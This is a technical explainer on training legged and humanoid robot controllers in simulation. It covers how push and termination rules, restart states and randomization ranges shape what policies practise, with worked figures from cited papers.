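A single push that changes the 35 kg humanoid's velocity by 0.5 m/s delivers 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 newton-seconds of momentum. Holding the robot off the ground takes a continuous upward force of 35 × 9.81 = 343 N, which delivers 343 newton-seconds every second, as much as about 20 such pushes. To imitate the hold with velocity changes alone, a simulator would have to add about 0.2 m/s upward at every control step, 50 times a second. Rudin and colleagues push their robots only sideways, once every 10 seconds.

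Some set-ups do include upward pushes. If a push gives the whole robot an upward speed $v$ and the legs keep their posture, it stays in the air for a time $t$ and rises to a height $z$:

$$t = \frac{2v}{g} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

The strongest upward push in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* is 1 m/s, which gives about 0.2 seconds of flight and 5 cm of height. Huang and colleagues limit vertical pushes to 0.2 m/s, which gives 0.04 seconds of flight and 2 mm of height. At 50 commands per second, that flight lasts two control steps, and the robot could keep its feet on the floor by extending its legs slightly.

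Even the larger pushes produce little time in the air. If the vertical speed is drawn evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, half the pushes point downward and the other half produce 0.1 seconds of flight on average. With one push every ten seconds, pushes keep the robot in the air for about 0.5% of its training time.

Policies that run or jump get more practice at being off the ground. A jump that raises the body by 30 cm lasts about half a second, and Huang and colleagues cite a controller for the two-legged robot Cassie that learned to walk, run and jump. This experience may even help at the start of a lift. The sprinting policy of Huang and colleagues does not observe the body's linear velocity, so a lift and a takeoff may produce similar observations for the first few hundredths of a second, because the feet lose their load in both. But every simulated jump ends in a landing, and no jump of this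 kind keeps a robot in the air for several seconds.

### Impossible in training

In such a set-up, the robot never hangs and no vine ever pulls its leg back, however long training lasts. This limit usually comes from the training set-up rather than the physics software, which can apply outside forces if a developer specifies them, as Dong and colleagues did.

Some conditions missing from the training distribution are much harder to add than others. A constant upward force on the trunk takes a few lines of code. Vegetation requires flexible objects that bend, wrap around a leg and tear, which the rigid terrain in these simulators doesn't include.

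### Possible but too rare

The training distribution can include a condition that comes up so rarely that the policy learns nothing from it. For scale, the training run of Rudin and colleagues used 1,500 updates, each on 98,304 samples taken 0.02 seconds apart, which add up to about 820 hours of walking.

Suppose a mishap, such as a foot wedging between two obstacles at an awkward angle, happens once in every 1,000 hours of walking. It would happen an average of 0.8 times in the whole run, and there is a 44% chance that it would never happen. If it does happen and lasts one second, it supplies 50 samples out of 147 million. PPO uses those samples in only two or three updates, and later updates can erase whatever the policy learned from them.

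Longer training helps. The humanoids in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* each train for 42,500 updates of the same size, or about 23,200 hours (more than two and a half years) of simulated walking. The same mishap would occur about 23 times in that period. But a company with 1,000 robots that each walk two hours a day would accumulate that many hours in 12 days, and the mishap would happen twice a day on average.

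Combinations of ordinary conditions, like the slippery floor, heavy bag and weak motors in the household example, become rare even faster. For $k$ independent quantities, the chance that all of them fall in their worst tenth is $0.1^k$. The table applies this formula to two published set-ups. Huang and colleagues draw several quantities once for each of 32,768 simulated robots, and *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* redraws them throughout training.

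| Quantities in their worst tenth together | Share of training | Robots out of 32,768 | Time out of 23,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 3,277 | 2,320 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 328 | 232 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 23 hours |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 14 minutes |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 0.003 | 8 seconds |

Huang and colleagues appear to randomly draw five kinds of quantity once per robot. If we count each kind as a single number, there is about a 70% chance that none of their robots has all five in the worst tenth. The times in the last column are upper limits, because that set-up starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the robot improves.

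Real conditions are often correlated, so a bad combination may be far more common outdoors than in training that draws each condition independently. Cold rain, for example, makes the ground slippery and can weaken the battery at the same time. But a neural network does not need to practise every combination. A policy that copes with low friction and a heavy load separately may cope reasonably well with both together. Otherwise, the published ranges would probably not work on real robots.

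A robot can also fail in an unusual combination of conditions for a reason that more training would not fix. In simulation, Huang and colleagues hit their sprinting robot with the strongest pushes from training, 50 times for each combination of speed and direction. It recovered from every push at 1 and 5.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s, above its maximum training speed of 5.5 m/s, it recovered from 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. The researchers attribute these failures to the motors, although the robot had not trained at that speed. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hip and knee joints ran at about 99% of their torque limits, which leaves almost no torque for recovery.

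### Within reach but avoided

A state can also disappear from the training data as the policy improves. For example, sprawled positions disappear once the robot rarely falls and each fall ends the episode.

Huang and colleagues report a less obvious example. They trained one policy to stand, turn on the spot, walk and run, and commanded the four skills equally often. In one version, a single network scored how closely the movement resembled human recordings of any of the four skills. Standing still when commanded to turn scored almost as well as turning. The policy learned to turn at 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6, and it kept both feet on the floor 97% of the time, compared with 33% in the recordings. It received many commands to turn during training but presumably took very few turning steps that it could learn from. When each skill had its own scoring network, with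 the same randomization ranges, the policy turned at 0.59 radians per second.

Developers can train a policy on states it would otherwise rarely visit. Rudin and colleagues send robots that complete the hardest terrain back to a randomly chosen level, partly to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses a skill it no longer practises. Huang and colleagues start 20% of episodes from moments in recorded movements, so that the policy experiences high speeds before it can reach them by itself.

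### What theory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which domain randomization provably works. They treat the simulator as a set of $N$ possible worlds, which share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in how the robot's actions change its state. They assume that training reaches the aim that Peng and colleagues wrote down, the highest average score over all the worlds, and they compare the resulting policy with the best possible one for the real robot:

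$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the total reward that the trained policy $\pi$ collects on the real robot, and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the most that any policy could collect there. Chen and colleagues call the difference $V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ the sim-to-real gap, but Tan and colleagues measured a different quantity.

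Their main result for a finite set of worlds is an upper limit on the gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{N^{3}H\log(NH)}\right)$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. The $O$ hides a constant factor. The limit on the gap grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so when an episode is four times as long, the possible loss per step falls by about half. This requires a policy with a memory, like the one in the puck experiments, to work out from its first steps which world it is in. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy has a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ in at least one such set of worlds.

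The formula describes a trend and is of little use for predicting how a particular robot will perform. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the limit drops below the worst possible gap only when $H$ exceeds $D^2N^3$. With 100 worlds and a $D$ of 50 steps, or one second, $H$ must exceed 2.5 billion steps, about a year and a half of continuous walking.

One step of the proof shows why the choice of worlds matters so much. Suppose there is some policy that loses at most $C$ points in every world. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its loss in one particular world can be much larger, but a world that training draws with probability $w$ contributes $w$ times its loss to the average. It follows that:

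$$\mathrm{Gap} \le \frac{C}{w}$$

If $C$ is 2 points and there are 100 equally likely worlds, the trained policy can lose up to 200 points in the real one. If the real world has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the limit is 200,000 points, which is too high to be useful in practice. If the probability is zero, there is no limit. In a continuous range, the chance of drawing any exact value is zero, so Chen and colleagues use the probability of drawing a world close to the real one and assume that the policy's score changes smoothly between neighbouring worlds.

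These results assume that the real system is one of the simulated worlds. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same assumption. If every simulated world has $f_i = 0$, a robot that someone lifts by the trunk violates this assumption, so neither paper's guarantees apply to that robot.

Lifting a robot can break other assumptions too. A hanging robot cannot return to the floor on its own, so there may be no finite $D$. Chen and colleagues prove that without a finite $D$, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. Their model also assumes that the world stays the same for a whole episode, but a person can grab a robot halfway through a walk.

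The theory allows for outside forces. Chen and colleagues give wind velocity, alongside friction, as an example of an unknown parameter, and a developer could treat the stiffness of a grip in the same way. According to *CompliantWBC*, the earlier controller GentleHumanoid did this for contact with the upper body, with spring stiffnesses between 5 and 250 N/m. Those values represent gentle contact, since a displacement of 10 cm produces between 0.5 and 25 N, and even the stiffest spring would have to stretch about 1.4 metres to carry a 35 kg robot. Dong and colleagues modelled stronger pulls, including suspension from a rope, and varied where the force acts, how long its cycle lasts and when it drops out.

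## How do episode endings and restarts decide which states are practised?

A policy can practise responding to a simulated outside force only if the episode keeps running while the force acts. Most training set-ups end an episode as soon as the robot seems to have fallen, then restart it in or near a normal stance. These ending and restart rules decide much of what the policy practises, but a table of randomized ranges shows at most the restart states.

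### Why developers end episodes early

Kim and Lee (2021), in *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot of about 25 kg, to walk on tiles that sink under its feet. They ended episodes early to use their samples efficiently and to keep the policy out of local minima, the two usual reasons for doing so. A local minimum is a poor habit, such as shuffling along on the knees, where any small change makes the robot perform worse.

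Ending an episode when the robot falls makes training much more efficient. Suppose a robot with an untrained policy falls after one second of a 20-second episode. If the episode continues, 95% of the samples come from a robot on the floor, and a reward for walking gives almost no guidance on getting up. If the episode restarts after each fall, nearly all the samples come from a robot that is standing, walking or tipping over.

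Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Walk With Less*, used Isaac Lab's standard walking tasks for the Unitree Go1, Unitree Go2 and ANYmal, which end an episode if any part of the robot except a foot touches the ground. They explain that this penalizes instability and stops the policy from exploiting odd or non-upright ways of moving.

But an early ending also leaves a gap in the data. Let $F$ be the set of states that end an episode, and $T$ the longest an episode can last. The share of training time $d(s)$ that the policy spends in a state $s$ is then:

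$$d(s)\ \propto\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P\big(s_t=s,\ \text{and none of } s_0,\dots,s_t \text{ is in } F\big)$$

If $F$ contains every state with the torso on the floor, $d(s)$ is zero for all those states and for every state that the robot can reach only through them, such as those in which it pushes itself back up onto its knees. Longer training does not help, because every term in the sum is zero. The developer has to shrink $F$ or start some episodes in states that the robot could otherwise reach only through $F$. A policy for getting up needs both changes, since an episode that starts on the floor would otherwise end at once.

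The gap carries over to any other model trained on the same data. To save simulation time, Affonso and colleagues trained a second network to predict how the robot moves, and replaced the last four of every 16 simulated steps with its predictions. The network does not predict endings such as collisions, so it may predict that a robot keeps going after hitting the ground. They consider this acceptable for walking on flat ground, where falls are rare, but warn that it could produce physically impossible data in tasks with frequent falls.

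### Failures and time-outs

An episode can also end because its time is up, and training has to handle that differently from a fall. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, learns by moving its estimate $V(s_t)$ towards a target $y_t$:

$$y_t=\begin{cases} r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1}) & \text{if the episode continues or time runs out}\\[2pt] r_t & \text{if the robot fails}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the current step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, typically 0.99 per step. After a failure, the target includes no future reward. After a time-out, it includes the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have received if the episode had continued. Using this estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

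If a robot earns one point per step for as long as it walks, its discounted future reward is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ points. A fall leaves only the last step's point, a loss of 99, even though the reward formula contains no penalty for falling. If the code treated time-outs as failures, a robot that was walking perfectly would take a similar loss at the end of every 20-second episode. The policy's observation normally doesn't include the time, so the last step looks like any other, and training would discourage good actions.

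Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the time-out treatment more widely in *Light-Loco-Parkour*. They trained a 90 cm humanoid to walk, climb and vault over boxes using a depth camera. An episode counts as timed out if the robot comes within 2 m of the edge of its terrain, or if a joint turns faster than 50 radians per second, which they treat as a numerical problem in the simulator. The policy loses no reward for these events, but the states that would have followed are still missing from the data.

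The effect of a failure also depends on the sign of the rewards. If penalties outweigh rewards, the robot loses points on average with each step, so the policy does best by falling quickly to end the episode. Developers avoid this by keeping the total reward positive or by adding a penalty for failure. Kim and Lee subtract 10 points for a failure. Their policy makes one decision every 0.75 seconds, and the rewards for posture, heading and low torque add up to at most 1.06 points per decision. A fall therefore cancels at least seven seconds of those rewards.

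### The rules in use

Two further papers study four-legged robots with an arm. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a Boston Dynamics Spot to walk on three legs while using the fourth to handle objects. *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-Contact Loco-Manipulation* (Sleiman, Mittal and Hutter, 2024) trains an ANYmal to go through spring-loaded doors and to open and close dishwashers. The table compares what counts as a failure in the five set-ups.

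| Paper and robot | What ends an episode as a failure |
|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, Laikago | pitch beyond 15°; trunk below 20 cm; any part except a foot touching the ground |
| Affonso and colleagues, Go1, Go2 and ANYmal | trunk or any other part except a foot touching the ground |
| Zhu and colleagues, Spot with arm | body touching the ground |
| Sleiman and colleagues, ANYmal with arm | trunk below 30 cm |
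| Chen and colleagues, *Light-Loco-Parkour* humanoid | torso contact above 1 N; trunk acceleration above 40 m/s²; tilt beyond 63°, with a 1% chance of ending at each step |

The 15-degree limit from 2021 is the strictest. On a 20-degree slope, a trunk parallel to the ground exceeds it, so a policy trained under that rule could practise on that slope only by holding its trunk closer to level. Kim and Lee trained on flat ground, where this did not matter. The limit in *Light-Loco-Parkour* is about four times as wide, and exceeding it does not end the episode immediately.

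### When a force on the torso counts as a fall

Papers often say that an episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, but the code may only measure force on the body. Sleiman and colleagues write that they would normally infer a fall from a large force on the trunk. This works if the ground is the only thing the trunk can touch in the simulator. A robot that leans on a door produces the same signal without having fallen.

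*Light-Loco-Parkour* ends an episode when the contact force on the robot's torso exceeds 1 N, about the weight of a 100-gram object, so even a light touch or a person's grip would end it. If a developer added a simulated gripper that held the robot by the torso but kept this rule, the episode would end at the first step of contact, and the policy would get no practice at being held. Training would also count that step as a failure, so if the policy could detect the gripper coming, it would learn to avoid it.

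Whether a hold ends the episode depends on how the developer simulates it. If a formula supplies the force, as it did for Dong and colleagues' rope, a contact sensor should not register it, because no simulated object touches the robot. Other rules can still end the episode. For example, a humanoid carried horizontally is tilted by 90 degrees, which exceeds the 63-degree limit.

Sleiman and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by dropping the force rule. Their episodes end when the trunk drops below 0.3 m, regardless of what is touching it, so a robot held at standing height would keep practising. Their policies completed 96% to 99% of attempts on the four tasks in simulation, and completed each task six times in a row on the real robot. They did not train a version with the force rule for comparison, so these results do not show how much the change helped. A height rule would also wrongly count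 a robot lying on a 40 cm platform as standing, and one crouching under a low table as fallen.

Imitation training often also ends an episode when the robot strays too far from the reference movement. For the climbing and vaulting skills in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, the limit is 25 cm between the robot's body and its position in the reference. If a person holds the robot still while the reference moves forward at 1 m/s, the episode ends after a quarter of a second. Lifting the robot by 30 cm also ends it, even if no contact rule applies. A controller trained this way therefore gets almost no practice in states far from the reference.

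### Endings that depend on chance

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, describe the problem with strict rules: once the robot breaks one, the episode always ends, so the policy learns nothing about recovering. They replace the certain ending with a probability. If $\delta_k$ is the chance of ending at step $k$, the reward at step $t$ counts with this weight:

$$\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)$$

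When $\delta$ is 0, later rewards are discounted as usual. When $\delta$ is 1 at any step, all later rewards have zero weight. Values in between reduce later rewards but still make recovery worthwhile. If $\delta$ is 0.01 for 50 steps, the weight after that one second is 0.37, compared with 0.61 for a robot that broke no rule. In *CaT*, $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation, so a motor that slightly exceeds its torque limit reduces later rewards less than one that far exceeds it.

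They tested this on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on torques, joint speeds, contacts and posture. Two versions that always cut off rewards when the robot broke any limit scored zero in simulation. The version that cut them off with some probability scored 683 points and exceeded a torque limit only 0.5% of the time. The number of limits probably explains much of this difference. If an untrained robot respected each of 60 limits 95% of the time, independently, it would respect all of them in only 5% of steps. A single strict rule about falling is much less of an obstacle, and the Isaac Lab tasks train well with one.

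*CaT* still treats trunk and knee collisions strictly, giving them a termination probability that can reach 100%. The simulation continues after such a collision, but a robot lying on its belly receives no reward while it stays there, so even this softer method does not teach it to get up.

In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen and colleagues apply the idea to falling itself. Once the humanoid tilts past 63 degrees, its episode has a 1% chance of ending at each of the 50 steps per second. On average, that leaves 100 steps, or two seconds, in which to recover. The chance that the episode is still running falls off as follows:

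| Time past 63° | Chance that the tilt rule has not ended the episode |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 78% |
| 1 second | 61% |
| 2 seconds | 37% |
| 4 seconds | 13% |

The torso rule often cuts this extra time short. A robot that lands on its chest immediately exceeds the 1 N limit, which ends its episode, so the extra time mostly helps robots that stagger or catch themselves on their hands and knees.

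To gather more varied experience, Chen and colleagues also exempt a random 10% of the simulated robots from the torso and acceleration rules, choosing a new 10% every 200 steps (four seconds). An exempt robot can keep practising while it lies on the floor or scrapes along a wall. The reward still discourages lying down, because the robot loses two points per step for each non-foot body part in contact with something, as much as it can earn by following the commanded speed perfectly.

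The critic also receives a signal indicating which robots are exempt. Without it, two robots in the same position would give the critic the same input, even if one was about to lose all its future reward and the other could continue. The critic could then only learn an average value that is wrong for both.

Of the rules compared here that monitor force on the torso, only this one can let an episode continue while the robot is being held. If a developer added a simulated gripper to this set-up, about one robot in ten could practise being held for up to four seconds at a time.

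### Where episodes begin

Restarts can put a robot into states that its own behaviour would never reach, but many developers use them cautiously. Kim and Lee always start the robot in a stable squat. In the walking stage of *Light-Loco-Parkour*, the joints start within 0.1 radians (6 degrees) of their normal angles and the body starts with a speed of up to 0.5 m/s. The published ranges include no initial tilt.

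Zhu and colleagues start their Spot from a much wider set of states:

- The body starts between 0.2 and 1.3 m above the ground.
- It rolls and pitches by up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) either way.
- Every joint, in the arm and the legs, starts anywhere in its range.

Many of these episodes begin with the robot in the air. If its feet reach about half a metre below the body, 73% of the starting heights put them above the ground, and from the highest starts the robot falls for 0.4 seconds and lands at 4 m/s. The robot spends an average of about 0.2 seconds per episode in the air, which is 1% of a full 20-second episode and roughly twice the share of airtime that upward pushes produce in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws*. The legs also start at random angles, so the policy has to get them under the body before landing.

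At the other end of the range, some starts may add very little. If a trunk 80 cm long starts at a height of 20 cm and pitches by 29 degrees, one end is 19 cm below the middle and almost touches the ground. Unless the code discards such starts, the body-contact rule ends them almost immediately. The policy then practises a narrower range than the published one, and readers can't tell this from any single setting in either list.

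Imitation training can also choose starts by *reference state initialization*, which begins each episode at a random moment of a reference movement, with the robot already in the matching pose. Chen and colleagues credit the method to *DeepMimic*, a 2018 paper on simulated characters that learn from recordings of movement. It lets the policy practise later parts of a movement that it would rarely reach because episodes end early. If an untrained policy has an 80% chance of surviving each second, it lasts ten seconds in only 11% of episodes that begin at the start, and it can't learn to land a jump if its episodes always end before the landing. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, the policy did not learn the difficult vaults and climbs without these starts, which expose it to moments such as the top of a vault.

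Sleiman and colleagues depend on random starting moments for a simpler reason. Their example of pulling a door open lasts 23.8 seconds, but their episodes last 15, so an episode that began at the start of the example could never reach its last 8.8 seconds. Starting at random moments lets the policy practise the whole example.

These starts lie on the reference movement, so they add little experience of anything the reference leaves out. Sleiman and colleagues shift the robot by up to 0.5 m and turn it by up to 30 degrees, but only when an episode begins at the start of the movement. They wanted to do this for starts at any point in the movement, but a random shift can put part of the robot inside the door, and such starts are hard to filter out. A developer who wants to start an episode with a leg already caught or a hand around the trunk would have the same problem. Hwangbo and colleagues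 avoided it for fallen poses by dropping the robot.

Too narrow a range of starting states can cause trouble on the real robot. When Sleiman and colleagues placed their ANYmal too far from the door or dishwasher, or too close to it, the policy made aggressive corrections and the robot sometimes fell. They give no distances, so these positions may have been inside or outside the half-metre range. Policies can also recover from situations that no episode starts in. The same robot learned to find and grasp a handle again after losing its grip, which never happens in the example movement.

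### Training a robot to get up

A policy that has never practised on the floor keeps sending commands to the motors during and after a fall. The robot's moving legs can hit someone nearby. In one incident, a robot kicked a person while falling.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* that no robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest held between 2012 and 2015, could get up by itself after a fall. Hwangbo and colleagues later trained a separate recovery policy for ANYmal, but a robot with two policies also needs a way to choose when to switch between them. Yang and colleagues set out to combine recovery and walking in one controller for the Jueying, a 40 kg four-legged robot.

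They began with two separate policies. For the recovery policy, they started episodes in random poses and rewarded the robot for returning to a stable stance on four feet. The reward had seven terms, including body pose, height and ground contact, and left out the terms for trotting. With this policy, the robot could roll onto its belly, push itself over with an elbow, free legs trapped under its body, and step to regain balance. A hand-written recovery routine with a fixed sequence of movements could handle only a narrow range of falls.

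They then copied the recovery and trotting policies into eight networks and trained them together. A ninth network sets eight weights at every step, and the controller uses the weighted average of the eight networks' parameters, so the robot can shift gradually from getting up to trotting. In one test, the real Jueying tripped three times in a row while chasing a virtual target and recovered each time without help. It took about 0.5 seconds to right its body and another 0.4 seconds to resume trotting. It also got up after being knocked over on a grassy slope. These runs are too few to show how often recovery would fail.

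The training algorithm may also have helped. Yang and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which stores and reuses past experience, whereas PPO discards each batch after learning from it. A stored sample of a fallen robot can still contribute to training long after the policy has stopped falling.

Training from these random starting poses fills part of the gap that early endings leave. It covers a robot that is lying on the ground and free to push against it, but not one that someone is holding down or that is hanging from a rope.

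### What looser rules cost

The main drawback of a looser termination rule is that robots spend more time collecting unhelpful samples. *Light-Loco-Parkour* exempts 10% of the robots, which can waste at most about a tenth of the data, and only if every exempt robot spends all its time on the floor. Removing the rule altogether would waste far more data early in training, when nearly every robot is falling.

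Without a rule against knee contact, the robot may also learn odd postures. A policy that crawls can earn part of the speed reward and may never discover walking. A penalty for each contact discourages this without ending the episode, but the developer has to choose its size. If it is too small, the robot may still crawl, and if it is too large, the policy may avoid contacts that would help it recover.

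Strict termination rules can also make a policy too cautious. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and narrow beams. The reward weights help explain why. Before penalties, a robot that stands still in front of a beam can get about 3.1 points per step for staying upright and for not turning when it has no command to turn. A robot that walks across at the commanded speed gets 5.1, but a fall ends its rewards. If a fall is worth nothing, attempting the crossing gives a higher expected reward than standing still only when the chance of success is above 3.1/5.1, or 61%. Early in training the chance is much lower, so the policy never gets the practice that would raise it.

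Chen and colleagues responded by adding 1.5 points per step for moving forward at 30% to 150% of the commanded speed. By the same estimate, this lowers the required chance of success to 47%. It also rewards a robot that slows down to cross carefully.

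## How do developers choose the ranges?

A range that is too narrow may exclude the real robot's properties, and one that is too wide can produce the cautious gaits that Tan and colleagues saw on the Minitaur. Developers choose ranges in six main ways. They rely on judgement or an earlier paper, measure the robot, widen the ranges as the policy improves, use an algorithm that tests the ends of each range, use one that searches for the widest distribution the policy can handle, or ask a language model.

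### Hand-tuning and inherited values

To tune the ranges by hand, a developer guesses them, trains a policy and tries it on the robot. The developer widens the ranges if the robot falls or narrows them if it walks sluggishly, then trains again. A training run took Huang and colleagues about 15 hours on eight graphics cards. Trying three widths for each of ten quantities in every combination would take 59,049 runs, so developers rely heavily on values that worked before.

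Six papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much of this reasoning is published. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) adapts its ranges from an earlier paper by the same group and compares them with narrower and wider ones. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) cites two earlier papers as the basis for its randomization. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), on robots that explore mazes, lists more than a dozen randomized quantities, including foot size and contact softness, but explains only one value. It randomizes the error in the robot's estimated position up to 0.20 m because that is the size of one cell in the robot's memory map.

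The other three papers describe their randomization without giving a reason for any range. Huang and colleagues call their randomization standard, and Zhu and colleagues list the randomized quantities without the ranges. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* applies the same ranges to about 1,000 robot designs with two, four or six legs.

A range taken from earlier work has at least worked on some robot, but it may suit another badly. *Unified Locomotion Transformer* varies the payload from 0 to 5 kg. The maximum is about a third of a Unitree Go2's weight but only 5% of the weight of the 100 kg humanoid that Cha and colleagues used.

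### What breadth costs

Since one behaviour has to work across the whole range, widening the range can cost performance. Friction shows this most simply. A robot on level ground can brake no harder than $\mu g$, so its shortest stopping distance from speed $v$ is:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs at least 14 cm to stop when the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.8 and at least 57 cm when $\mu$ is 0.2. If the policy has to avoid slipping at 0.2 and can't sense how slippery the floor is, it brakes gently on every floor.

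In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) asked whether legged robots needed randomized physics. They used a simulator with fixed physics to train a Laikago to trot and to pace, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together. Both gaits worked on the real robot. They then increased one difficulty at a time and recorded the most extreme value at which the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds.

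| Change | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 ± 3 kg | 10 kg | 20 ± 3 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms | 17 ± 1 ms | 16 ms |
| Lowest joint stiffness $k_p$ (normally 40) | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Uphill slope | 11 ± 1° | 4° | 13 ± 1° | 4° |
| Sideways force for 5 seconds | 50 ± 7 N | not measured | 43 ± 2 N | not measured |

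The simulated figures are averages over three policies, but Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on the robot. They attribute the successful transfer to small modelling errors. The real robot's delay was usually under 4 ms and its body mass was typically within 5% of the manufacturer's figure, both well within what the policies tolerated.

An earlier group had failed to transfer similar gaits directly to the same robot model. Xie and colleagues traced the difference in results to two design choices. Their policies failed on the robot when they removed the body's velocity from the observation or raised the proportional gain $k_p$ from 40 to 160. Randomizing mass, inertia, $k_p$ and delay did not make either version work.

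Randomization also made some forms of robustness worse. For the pacing policy without velocity readings, it raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 ms but lowered the tolerated extra mass from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. The tolerated sideways force also fell from 22 to 13 N, but this result is uncertain because there were three policies per setting.

Of the conditions in these tests, that sideways force is the most like a person leaning on the robot. None of the policies in the table had trained with it, but the ordinary trotting policy still withstood 50 N, about a fifth of the robot's weight. A policy can therefore cope with some conditions omitted from training, and randomizing other quantities may not help it do so.

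Randomization also reduced the top speed of the trotting policy that already worked, from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, from 0 to 20 ms, the policy tolerated a delay of 32 ms instead of 17 ms. They concluded that developers should find out which modelling errors matter and randomize only those quantities. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 ms, for example, would be right at the limit of what policies trained without delay can tolerate.

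These experiments covered moderate gaits on one robot. Xie and colleagues did not test changes in floor friction because friction had not caused them trouble. They expected larger gaps between simulation and reality for running and jumping.

Cha and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall. They trained policies with three range widths and tested them in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with its parameters set to the best available estimates for the real robot.

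| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each link | ±20% | ±40% | ±60% |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Added joint damping (Nm·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The middle (reference) setting followed the forward command most accurately, and the narrow one did worst. Sideways and turning accuracy hardly changed. Because all the ranges widened together, it is unclear which quantity mattered. The reference setting was also only 0.06 m/s more accurate than the wide one. In another test with estimated parameters and a command of 0.8 m/s, the randomized policies averaged 0.42 m/s, which implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s. Differences between tests may therefore be larger than the difference between the reference and wide settings.

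The two studies suggest that the useful width of the ranges depends on how well the developer knows the robot. The Laikago's mass and delay were close to their simulated values. TOCABI's motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears, which make the joint torque harder to predict, so a policy trained on narrow ranges was more likely to encounter conditions it hadn't trained on.

### Measuring the robot first

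A developer who measures the robot's physical properties, a process called *system identification*, can centre the ranges on the measured values and make them narrower. Weighing the trunk is easy, but the rotational inertia of an assembled robot and the true output of its motors are harder to measure directly.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, estimate these values from recordings of the robot moving. They replay the recorded motor commands in the simulator and look for the settings $\theta$ that best reproduce the recorded motion. Leaving out the weights, they minimize this quantity:

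$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\text{clips}}\ \sum_{t}\big\|x^{\text{real}}_{t+1}-x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1}(\theta)\big\|^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state and $\theta_0$ is the starting estimate. Each clip begins with the simulated robot in the recorded state and runs for several steps, so small errors in $\theta$ can build up and become visible. The last term penalizes estimates far from $\theta_0$.

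The method uses an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm draws a batch of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them in parallel, and moves and reshapes the distribution according to how well they score. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method doesn't need torque sensors or equations for the simulator's derivatives.

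The settings include the trunk's mass, centre of mass and inertia, plus a limit for each motor. If the PD controller requests a torque $\tau_{\text{PD}}$, the simulated motor delivers:

$$\tau_{\text{motor}}=\kappa\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{PD}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

With $\kappa$ at 25 Nm, a request for 10 Nm produces 9.5 Nm, but a request for 30 Nm produces only 20.8 Nm. Randomizing motor strength cannot reproduce this, because it scales all torques by the same factor.

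The recordings have to contain movements that reveal the unknown values. Walking in a straight line, for example, reveals little about the trunk's rotational inertia. Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore make a first estimate from ordinary movements, then search for walking commands that maximize the *Fisher information* $F$, which measures how strongly the recorded motion depends on the unknown values. For a single unknown value, any unbiased estimate has a variance of at least $1/F$. If a sharper turn makes the motion twice as sensitive to the inertia, $F$ rises fourfold and the smallest possible standard error halves.

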